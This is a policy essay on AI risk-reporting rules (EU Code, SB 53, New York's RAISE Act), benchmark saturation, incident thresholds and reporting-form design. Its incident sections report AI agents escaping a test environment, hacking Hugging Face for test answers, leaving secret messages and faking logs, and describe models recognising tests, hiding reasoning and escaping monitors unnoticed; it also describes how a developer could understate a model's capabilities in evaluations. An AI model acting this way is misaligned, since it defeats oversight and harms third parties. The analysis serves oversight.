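The state lists are clearly incomplete, as the examples of manipulation and the supervised hacker show. Some omissions may be deliberate, since legislators may have wanted a narrow law about the most extreme events. The Code's four categories are also incomplete, but its drafters knew this and added the duty to look further. The premise is therefore much weaker for the Code, because a developer can't excuse a missed risk just because Appendix 1.4 doesn't mention it.

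Both law and incentives affect whether developers test only for listed risks. The state laws allow developers to test for anything but require summaries only of catastrophic risk assessments. Some developers go further. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, has a threshold for models that speed up AI research, an ability that none of the state definitions mentions. The claim that developers test only for listed risks is therefore too strong, and it is more defensible to say that they will cut unlisted tests first when time is short.

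Under the Code, a developer that identifies a fifth systemic risk must treat it much like the other four. It has to run evaluations, model how the harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring the risk after release. It also needs outside evaluators unless an exemption applies. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company close to launch could avoid this work by deciding that a possible risk was not systemic, and the vague criteria would make that decision easy to defend.

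The requirement for open-ended testing doesn't fully solve this problem. Signatories must look for unexpected behaviour, but they do so while evaluating a risk they have already identified. A team testing a model's hacking skills might notice something unrelated, but the Code doesn't clearly require anyone to explore the model without a particular risk in mind.

Developers must describe in the Model Report how they searched for other risks. If one company considered 30 possible risks and another considered three, an AI Office official can ask the second company why. This makes the open duty more than a formality, provided that somebody at the office has time to compare the answers. The chairs shared this worry, writing that it was "nobody's job" at the office to scan the frontier of AI development, and asked for a foresight unit to do so.

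Amending the Code is slow compared with the reporting it requires. Signatories must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but reviews of the Code could be two years apart, leaving time for four rounds of updates between them. The original drafting took about a year and involved more than 1,400 participants. If a new danger appeared just after one review, and the next began two years later and took as long as the original drafting, the revised list of risks would arrive about three years after the danger appeared. That estimate is pessimistic because the chairs expected later reviews to be less thorough.

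In New York, the law could take about two years to cover a new danger. If one appeared in February 2028, the state's next annual report would be due in January 2029. California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect a year later. If New York's legislature moved at that speed after the report, the new definition would apply from January 2030.

States can move faster when politicians already agree. New York rewrote the RAISE Act, including its definition of the harms it covers, about three months after Governor Hochul signed the original. But Hochul and legislative leaders had agreed on the changes before she signed it, and they were copying California's text, so they didn't have to decide how to handle an unfamiliar capability. ARI expects state legislatures to be able to keep their laws updated, since many pass hundreds of bills a year, and its warning is about Congress.

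Changing the definition could take longer now that three states share it. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the shared rules as a de facto national standard, which saves developers from complying with three different lists. But any mistake in California's wording is now in all three statutes, and a state that corrected it alone would give up some of the uniformity that made the definition attractive.

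The lock-in argument therefore applies most strongly to the state definitions of catastrophic risk and much less to the Code. It hardly applies to capability thresholds or test methods, which developers can change whenever they like.

### What a looser list would allow

The main argument for fixed categories also rests on developers' freedom to change their own thresholds and methods. A developer that can add a risk when the evidence changes can usually also remove one when the results become inconvenient. ARI points out that under SB 53 a company can discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". Most of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced weakened or removed them.

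Suppose Larkfield finds that its new model is unusually good at persuading people to change their political views. Harmful manipulation is one of the four specified risks, so Larkfield has to define a tier for it, test the model and report the results to the AI Office. If the Code contained only the open duty, Larkfield could leave the risk out by arguing that older models were also persuasive and that the risk was therefore not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

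A fixed category doesn't guarantee a serious assessment. ARI notes that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for what a company does, so a developer could in effect say that it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. But the developer would have to publish that position on biological weapons, a subject it could leave out of an open list, and journalists and customers could respond.

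Looser wording can also give companies more influence over what the rules mean. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could spread news of an emerging risk quickly, but it could also lead signatories to agree that the four specified risks are enough, much as Edelman's theory would predict.

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that a group of members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing last-minute changes to the Code that weakened its provisions on risk assessment. Reopening the list of risk categories every few months would let regulators add new dangers sooner, but it would also give companies more chances to lobby for the removal of old ones. To reduce that risk, the rules could let the AI Office add a category quickly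 but require a full review before anyone could remove one. Neither the Code nor any of the three state laws makes that distinction.

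## Have new capabilities outrun those categories?

The main capability jumps and incidents of 2026 fell largely within categories that regulators or developers had already named. The tests for those categories went out of date much sooner than the categories themselves, and California's threshold for reporting an incident was too high to cover a serious breach. In each case, it helps to distinguish between a missing category, a wrong threshold, and a category whose tests no longer gave useful results.

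### A jump in hacking ability

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software.

The EU Code already covered cyber offence, the state laws covered it in part, and leading developers were testing for it, so this did not need a new category.

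The tests were a bigger problem. Cybench is a public benchmark of 40 hacking challenges from human competitions, and Anthropic ran 35 of them. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 100%. A reader who saw only these scores would conclude that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than Opus 4.6.

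A harder test showed a difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview an average of 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, in three of its ten attempts.

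In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, as quoted in the newsletter kenhuangus, Anthropic called Cybench "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". That comment was more useful to readers than the score of 100%. A template with a line for the score and no room for comment would have left it out.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview's ability to exploit known flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). Some people had thought the model was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes this view partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models already scored close to the maximum. The gap between them became clear once researchers released harder benchmarks.

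The highest achievable score on a benchmark isn't always 100%, which makes it harder to recognise when the benchmark has expired. ExploitGym, one of the newer tests, contains 898 software flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI treats 65%, or about 584 flaws, as a perfect score. A model that succeeded on 550 would have a raw score of 61%, which appears to leave plenty of room for improvement, even though the model would have reached 94% of Epoch AI's maximum.

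Epoch AI found no suitable benchmark for how well models find new flaws in source code. Existing tests mostly measured how well models exploit known flaws, and none that measured finding new ones still had room for higher scores. Epoch AI looked instead at how many serious flaws 21 organisations recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and more searching will find more flaws even if the model is no better than the last one. When the maintainers of curl, a very heavily checked code library, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw.

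Capability thresholds that developers described in words held up better than the tests. Fortune reports that OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattacks concerns whether a model can carry out sophisticated attacks on its own. That threshold was still meaningful in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI decided its Astra model had reached it.

### How quickly a benchmark expires

Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

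A score of 5% means one success for every 19 failures, and 97.6% means about 41 successes for every failure. The odds of success therefore grew about 770-fold in 14 months, doubling roughly every six weeks. At a steady pace, the best score would have gone from 10% to 90% in about nine months. Outside that range, a benchmark does little to separate one model from another.

If the EU Code's six-monthly reports had included a field for this benchmark, its scores would have been useful for one or two updates. The next review of the Code might then have been more than a year away.

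Tests of dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity don't seem to last longer than mathematics tests, even though developers compete hard for high scores in mathematics. AISI tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. By the time Mythos Preview appeared, the doubling time was closer to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder, and the newest models had saturated AISI's test suite. Over two years, the tasks would become eight times as long at the earlier rate and about 34 times as long at the later one. A test that its designers expected to stay hard until the next review could become too easy well before then.

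AISI's two simulated attacks became outdated in roughly this way. When AISI first reported on Mythos Preview, the model could not complete the second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment. By June, a stronger version had completed it in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI. AISI had already warned that simulations without active defenders would soon stop distinguishing the best models from one another, and it planned to add defenders.

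A field that names a risk stays useful longer than one that names a benchmark, because its meaning doesn't depend on how good models are. "Cyber offence" was a sensible category two years before Mythos Preview, when the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, and it still is. A benchmark has a fixed difficulty and a maximum score. Once a law or template names a benchmark, developers also have a reason to train models for it, which can raise the score more than the ability it is meant to measure.

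But when a template names a benchmark such as Cybench, anyone can compare four models on it, whereas a field labelled only "your cyber evaluations" lets each developer choose a test that suits it. An expired benchmark is still useful, because a score of 100% shows that the model can do everything in the test, which may be enough to justify strong safeguards. However, the score can't show how much further the model's abilities go, or whether the next model is more dangerous.

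### Agents that left their test environment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, apparently to find the answers to the test. One of the models behind the agents was unreleased.

Every list included this general type of event, both as a cyberattack and as a loss of control. But the duty to report an incident depends on a separate term, "critical safety incident", which California, New York and Illinois define identically.

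*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined that definition soon after the breach. Three of the definition's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires no harm, but an incident must meet all three of its conditions.

| Condition | Why the breach might meet it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | It may just have used every means available to solve the task |
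| This happened outside a test designed to produce that behaviour | OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment | The model was still taking a hacking test |
| It showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe | The agents attacked an outside company without instructions to do so | Nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited |

On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. About two weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that no state law required. They found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which is strong evidence for the condition on deception.

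Arnold and Llerena point out that this arrangement is circular, because a company or regulator may need a detailed investigation to know whether an incident is reportable, but the report is meant to reveal those details. Even a reportable incident would not have produced much information, because the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

The voluntary investigation was also limited. It covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

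A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report for every cyber incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, since an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the important one. But few companies are large enough for the law to cover, and the reports are short, so California could probably lower the threshold considerably without overwhelming anyone.

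Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes similar to this breach, and none of them triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law. It also notified EU authorities about the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another.

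In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cyber evaluations. A company can adjust a rating like this in small steps, but under the state laws an incident is either reportable or not.

California's threshold was wrong from the start rather than outdated. The law would have missed the same breach on the day it took effect, because legislators chose to require either serious harm or a demanding combination of conditions. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed bill before it, believes the earlier bill would have covered the breach. Nobody can test that, but it suggests that the gap came from political compromise rather than a lack of foresight.

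### Models in use before release

Developers often use their most capable models inside the company for weeks or months before anyone else can. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that these models may have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls, sometimes with fewer safeguards than a public version. A model could interfere with safety research, or an employee could misuse the model.

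The laws already mention this risk. California and New York require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The EU Code calls for a description of how a developer has used its model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. But Delaney and colleagues find that developers have wide discretion over what to report.

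A model could also go through its entire internal-only phase without appearing in a summary, even if the developer met every deadline. California requires a summary of internal-use risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model 42 days later. If a quarterly summary is equally likely to fall due on any day, there is about a 46% chance that one falls due within a 42-day period. A longer phase, such as the roughly six months that OpenAI spent using and testing GPT-4, would include at least one due date.

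A model that can do a large part of an AI researcher's job could speed up its developer's progress, so evaluators test for this risk with difficult research and software tasks. These tests are also becoming too easy. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and would have needed more hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on background trends and information from Anthropic.

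Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report internal models' scores on a few public benchmarks, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. They note that both may already be close to saturation for the most capable models. If a lawmaker copied these examples into a rule, the rule would start with benchmarks that might soon stop being useful.

Developers can replace a benchmark with evidence from their own work, but outsiders find that evidence harder to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures don't show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. The pace of development is closer to what people worry about than a score on a set of tasks, but only Anthropic can measure its own pace, whereas an outside evaluator such as METR can rerun the tasks.

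### Models that recognise tests or hide their reasoning

Some changes weaken the evidence in every category. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently from how it would in real use. Evaluators can also learn a lot from the reasoning a model writes while it works, but only if the important steps appear there.

Anthropic measures test recognition with tools that look inside the model. A separate AI judge then rates each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the recognition seems to have influenced something the model did. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the behavioural audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how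 much.

That omission matters more than the 43% figure, which is compatible with testers either underestimating or overestimating how often a model misbehaves. A model might misbehave in 10% of situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 5.7% of them and underestimate the real rate by almost half. A model could also behave worse in a test because it believes that nothing real is at stake, in which case testers would overestimate the rate.

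Models can also now do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without any written working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models could also leave specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts.

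In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape from simulated closed environments while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the 45% excludes the 64% of all runs in which the model refused to try. With those runs included, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. A field labelled "undetected escapes" could contain either number. The test used a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

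In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from this work at AISI that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and a large team at OpenAI (2026) also expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. OpenAI had little to gain from that conclusion, because it treats monitoring as a core part of its safety cases.

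If a model recognises that it is being tested, the result is less trustworthy whatever risk the test covers, so it would make little sense to add test recognition as a fifth specified risk. The EU Code partly addresses this problem by requiring a Model Report to mention developments such as humans becoming less able to follow a model's written reasoning. The state laws have no similar requirement, so a California developer could summarise a reassuring test in full and leave out that the model had probably recognised it as a test.

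### Persuasion, dropped and kept

OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories of its safety framework in April 2025. It had previously rated each major model on its ability to persuade people, as well as on biological weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. It planned to address persuasion instead through its usage rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

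There is a reasonable argument for this. A persuasive message does little harm until somebody spreads it to many people, and a company that runs its own service can look for accounts that do so. Laboratory tests of persuasion may also be a poor guide to what happens in an election. But misuse investigations start only after release, and they don't work once people can download a model and run it themselves.

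Three months later, the EU Code included harmful manipulation among its four specified risks. OpenAI had just dropped a closely related risk from its own list, but because it signed the Code, it had to assess harmful manipulation for the AI Office.

The Code kept attention on the risk of manipulation but could not supply a method for measuring it. Signatories were still discussing how to assess manipulation in March 2026, eight months after the Code appeared. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, an account of their July meeting, does not mention the subject. That meeting covered monitoring after release and what developers may do when a competitor releases an unsafe model.

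A compulsory category without a good test invites box-ticking. Larkfield could have 200 volunteers each talk to its model for ten minutes about a tax policy, and report that their opinions moved by an average of three points on a 100-point scale. The result would be specific and true, and would be enough to fill in a field for manipulation. But nobody knows how to use it to estimate the effect on a country of 50 million people who talk to the model every day for a year. A plain statement that no adequate test exists would be more useful to the AI Office, although a developer might worry that it looked like non-compliance.

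Some tests are now appearing, including one from Anthropic that measures how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better on it than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The test doesn't measure whether real people would change their beliefs, which is closer to manipulation in the Code's sense. The Code may have encouraged Anthropic to develop the test, but Anthropic also has its own rules against influence operations and might have developed it anyway.

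### Which layer aged fastest

Test methods became outdated fastest. Cybench, METR's hardest software tasks and AISI's simulated attacks stopped distinguishing or challenging the best models, while the risks they were meant to measure stayed the same. FrontierMath took 14 months to reach that point.

Tests are also the easiest layer to replace. Researchers had released new cyber benchmarks by June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and no legislature had to approve them. California's incident threshold is less likely to become obsolete, but a mistake in it can last much longer because correcting it requires a new statute. A rule that named a benchmark would become obsolete as quickly as the benchmark, yet be as slow to correct as a law.

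The list of risks has aged least, but the evidence for that is biased. Companies and institutes test for dangers they have already named, and the incidents that became public in 2026 involved hacking, which is unusually easy to notice because the victim has security logs. A harm that built up slowly, such as millions of people relying on a model's bad advice, might leave no such record. The state lists also still omit large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research, which the Code or some developers recognise as risks. The lack of visible disasters in those areas is weak evidence that the lists are complete.

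## What makes a form harder to complete without informing anyone?

A regulator can replace an outdated benchmark or add a missing risk, but a developer can still fill in the new field without informing anyone. Better wording helps because the developer must then either give a specific fact or write something false. Readers often can't tell which, so somebody also has to check the answers.

### How STREAM discourages empty answers

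McCaslin and colleagues wanted developers to be able to meet STREAM only "via genuinely informative reporting". They removed items whose value to a reader was unclear and split broad questions into narrow ones. Instead of asking "Does it describe how the test was developed?", a grader checks whether the report gives the question-writers' experience and whether anybody independently reviewed the answer key. "Experts developed the test with care" would satisfy the broad question but neither narrow one.

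The scoring rules stop a developer from substituting an easy detail for an important one. To earn half a point, a report must contain everything in a criterion's minimum. For a human baseline, the minimum is the number of participants and their qualifications, and to earn the full point the report must also explain how the testers recruited them. A developer that describes its recruitment at length but omits the number of participants gets no points.

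Several criteria require an answer even when there is nothing to report. A developer must give results under different test conditions or state that it didn't try any. It must also disclose any notable disagreement about what the results meant, or state that there was none. In the template, some of these items are a choice between "was" and "was not". Readers can therefore see when a developer hasn't answered, and a former employee could contradict a developer that falsely says it had nothing to report.

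The criterion on falsification is probably the hardest to meet with standard text. The developer must state what evidence would have significantly changed its conclusion. For the full point, it must also state whether it recorded those conditions before testing, either in public or with a credible third party. In the worked example, a fictional developer gives two government institutes five conditions in advance and promises to raise the model's risk level if at least three are true. One condition is that the model's help improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. If two turn out to be true, readers know the model was one condition away from the higher level.

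Developers can withhold sensitive details if an independent party attests to them, so "too sensitive to publish" is a weaker excuse for leaving a field empty. But an attestation can also be box-ticking, because "We have reviewed the withheld material" could mean an hour's reading or a month's work. A good attestation would list who read what, how long they spent, and what they asked the developer to change.

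STREAM still has weak points. Some requirements apply only where relevant, such as mentioning anything about how human experts were recruited that might have biased the baseline. McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored one of these. The criterion on future performance is also easy to satisfy. Almost any company could write "We expect better tools to bring modest gains over the next six months, with no change in risk level", and that would probably earn half a point. There is little evidence on whether STREAM changes what developers write, because the three reports that Reed and colleagues scored came out before it did.

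### Rewriting one field

The field that Larkfield had to fill in read, "Describe how you elicited the model's best performance on this test." A more precise version might read:

> "Give the score after one, four and 16 attempts per question, and explain how you chose the attempt that counted. State the model version, active safeguards, tools, time limit and sampling settings, and how many questions the model refused. List every other setup you tried on this test, with its score. If you did not do something this form asks about, write 'not done'."

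Neither of Larkfield's vague answers would fit. "Industry best practice" isn't a score, and "custom fine-tuning" would have to appear in the list of setups with a result beside it. For models that work as agents, the list should also describe the harness, because the same model can perform differently in a different one. OpenAI uses "harness" to mean the setup around a model that affects how it uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes.

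Suppose Larkfield is determined to make its model look weak. It could set the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, close to zero. The model would then give almost the same answer every time, and might score 37% after one attempt, 37% after four and 38% after 16. Every figure would be true, but many readers would conclude that the model had reached its limit, even though the extra attempts had hardly tested it. An expert might notice the temperature among the sampling settings, but Larkfield could pick a slightly higher value that looked less suspicious.

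Larkfield could also manipulate the list of other setups. If an engineer found a prompt that raised the score to 52%, the company could call that run "debugging" and leave it out, though a court might find this misleading. Telling the engineer not to try the prompt at all would be safer, because Larkfield would then have no result to hide. The same would be true if its lawyers discouraged research into a risk.

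The precise field is still an improvement. One person can write "industry best practice" in a minute without checking whether it is true. To get around the new wording, Larkfield has to run a poor test on purpose, forbid a better one, or omit a result that its engineers have seen. More people would know about the deception, and the company's logs and messages might contain evidence that an auditor or a whistleblower could use.

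Repeating a test to get a more precise result also costs money. Sixteen attempts at a multiple-choice question are cheap, but sixteen at a hacking task that takes many hours may not be. The form therefore has to accept "not done", preferably with a reason.

### Longer forms, shorter forms and no form at all

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking developers for much less than STREAM does. It warns of "compliance washing", where a developer satisfies a rule by disclosing something incomplete or flattering. It suggests a short card, displayed wherever people download or use a model. For each test, the developer names the ability it measures, the metric, and the model's score without worked examples in the prompt.

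Even a card this short can reveal gaps. In the sample card for a version of OLMo 2, an openly available model, that score is missing for six of the nine capability tests. But the safety section gives only one number for six datasets combined, without naming the metric. Developers also choose which tests to include, so a company could fill in the card perfectly and still leave out its most worrying result.

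*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers the people and conditions behind a test, including who ran it, what access they had, who paid them and who reviewed their work. It scores 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly they covered each of nine such items. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was evaluated, but only 0.35 for the testers' access and resources and 0.15 for how the testers were selected and paid. A report could get full marks on review by saying that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why. These details would help a reader of Larkfield's report, because a reassuring result deserves less trust if the testers had two days and a model that refused half the questions.

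*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids asking developers to fill in anything. Its software collects published results from existing databases, combines them with information about each benchmark, and shows readers which fields are empty. It doesn't grade the developer. In summary mode, it reports a missing technical setting in a plain sentence, for example that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

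They applied it to 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. They also compared 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none.

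A developer can't box-tick a form that software fills in, but the software can find only what somebody has published in a source it reads. An empty field may mean the developer published the information in a PDF that the software doesn't read, and a dangerous capability evaluation that a company keeps private won't appear. If regulators began to reward complete records, developers could also publish the temperature and time limit for every test without revealing how hard they had tried.

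Settings also don't show the judgements behind a result. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points where developers have to make decisions that better science alone can't settle. Under each heading, developers would enter their decisions and the principles behind them. The office wouldn't prescribe the decisions, but it could compare them across companies and challenge the unusual ones.

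One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. A model that answered 60 of 200 questions correctly, got 60 wrong and refused 80 would score 30% if refusals counted as failures, 50% if the testers left them out, and 70% if they counted as successes. OpenAI's choice is cautious, because it risks overestimating a dangerous ability rather than missing one. OpenAI disclosed the choice, but a reader could easily take it for a technical detail. Under the taxonomy, a company that counted refusals as failures would have to defend that choice under the same heading.

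The taxonomy would create new opportunities for box-ticking, because a developer could justify every decision by writing that it had "balanced safety and usefulness". Officials would have to insist on reasons that could have led to a different decision, and add headings when developers started making new kinds of judgement.

### A fixed core with room around it

One form could combine the best parts of these designs. The table shows how to combine them and how a developer might still complete the form without giving useful information.

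| Part of the form | What it would contain | A likely empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | Items that keep their meaning as models improve, such as the version tested and the number of attempts | True figures from a weak test |
| Required open section | Important findings that no field covers, and the best argument against the developer's conclusion | A counterargument that is easy to dismiss |
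| Explained departures | For each skipped item, the fact that makes it uninformative for this model | "Not applicable" |
| Date and expiry | The version of the form, and the conditions under which each result goes out of date | Conditions that will never occur |

The template's core would make reports comparable, so it should be small and rarely change. The number of attempts will probably still matter in five years, but Cybench scores became uninformative once several models scored close to 100%.

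The open section would give developers a place for comments such as Anthropic's warning that Cybench could no longer measure the best models. EvalCards include free-text footnotes, but developers can leave them blank. A general request to "add anything relevant" could also produce the kind of boilerplate that fills companies' risk-factor disclosures. Delaney and colleagues make a narrower request in their standard for reports on internal AI use, asking developers to present the strongest counterarguments to their own safety conclusions and acknowledge their uncertainty. Under that standard, Larkfield would have to write that its model might pass the 50% threshold with more attempts, or risk embarrassment if a critic pointed it out.

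Delaney and colleagues also want developers to explain why any evidence they leave out would be uninformative, since readers otherwise can't distinguish a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. They give METR's assessment of GPT-5 as an example. METR explicitly stated that it skipped some tests for sabotage because the model wasn't capable enough as an agent to make them necessary. That reason depends on a fact about the model, so METR could not truthfully reuse it for a much more capable one, whereas "not applicable" could stay in a report for years.

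Expiry conditions would stop old results from reassuring readers for too long. Staufer and colleagues recommend that evaluators state when their findings will become obsolete, for instance after substantial further training. Delaney and colleagues say that a developer should send the regulator an update within 14 days if new evidence invalidates its safety case, and should report every three months even if little has changed.

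A benchmark could also expire once a model reaches 90% of the highest achievable score. On ExploitGym, where Epoch AI treats 65% as perfect, that would happen at about 58%. Developers could run the old test alongside its replacement for one more report so that readers could connect the two sets of scores. The regulator could list the named tests in a dated annex, which would let it replace them without the slow process of amending a law or code.

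### Would a safety case work better?

With a template, the regulator decides which questions matter. The main alternative is a safety case, which requires the developer to make the argument for releasing the model. A developer could fill in all 28 items of STREAM for every test without explaining why the results together justify release.

Delaney and colleagues recommend safety cases for models that developers use internally. To argue that a model won't sabotage the company's research, for example, a developer would address its means, motive and opportunity. The developer might say that the model lacks the necessary skills, shows no inclination to cause harm, and couldn't cause it without setting off an alarm. The argument about skills is the most likely to weaken as models improve, so if readers know that the whole case rests on it, they can tell that the next model may need a new case.

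A safety case can adapt to dangers that no template anticipated. But each developer chooses its own argument, which makes safety cases hard to compare. It is also easier for a developer to write a persuasive argument about the hazards it has studied than to notice one it missed.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes of the crash. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash.

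Haddon-Cave found that the safety case for the Nimrod had become a paperwork exercise, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ supported the result without reading BAE's reports.

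A required field on the first page for the number of hazards still open or unclassified could have helped here, because BAE Systems would have had to either disclose that most of the work was unfinished or give a false number. Safety cases and templates can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses if a report uses fixed fields for the facts readers need to compare and an argument to explain what those facts mean.

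QinetiQ's role is also a warning about attestations. It was the Nimrod's independent adviser, and its approval made the safety case look more reliable than it was. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short and easy to understand, and having people who knew the aircraft write them.

AI developers could easily assume that a new model is "safe anyway" because its predecessor caused no disaster. A developer that reaffirms last quarter's safety case should therefore have to state what it checked before doing so. Delaney and colleagues' requirement for counterarguments would also help. They note that such self-criticism is already common in aviation.

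### What regulators can check

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Martino Lena explains that since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It has used these powers most visibly so far to send developers formal requests for information, which began later that month. Its power to run evaluations could be more useful against empty answers, because officials could repeat Larkfield's test at a normal temperature and see whether the score rose.

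That would take skilled staff and computing time, but the office wouldn't need to repeat every test. Suppose it reran a random tenth of the tests in each report, and a developer had manipulated three of them each time. The chance of catching at least one would be about 27% for each report and about 72% over four. The developer would also have to explain to its own engineers why it was taking that risk.

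The office can also receive details that would be dangerous to publish. Delaney and colleagues recommend a separate confidential annex on insider threats, because a description of a company's access controls could help a malicious employee get around them. But confidentiality also protects the company from scrutiny, since outsiders can't tell whether the annex contains a serious analysis or a page of assurances.

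Martino Lena thinks access won't be enough while developers largely define for themselves what counts as safe or as adequate testing. If a developer's criteria are vague, an official who has every document may still be unable to show that the developer broke them.

California relies more on the fear of being caught in a false statement. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements, and the ban works best when a form's fields are precise, because an investigator could disprove an answer such as "we tried no other setup". But nobody routinely checks the answers, and ARI expects that, without strong outside verification, the law may be enforced "only in fairly egregious cases".

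The penalty alone may be a weak deterrent. With a maximum of $1 million per violation and a 2% chance of detection, the expected cost of one false answer is at most $20,000, or 0.004% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The damage to a company's reputation could be much greater, but only if somebody discovers the falsehood.

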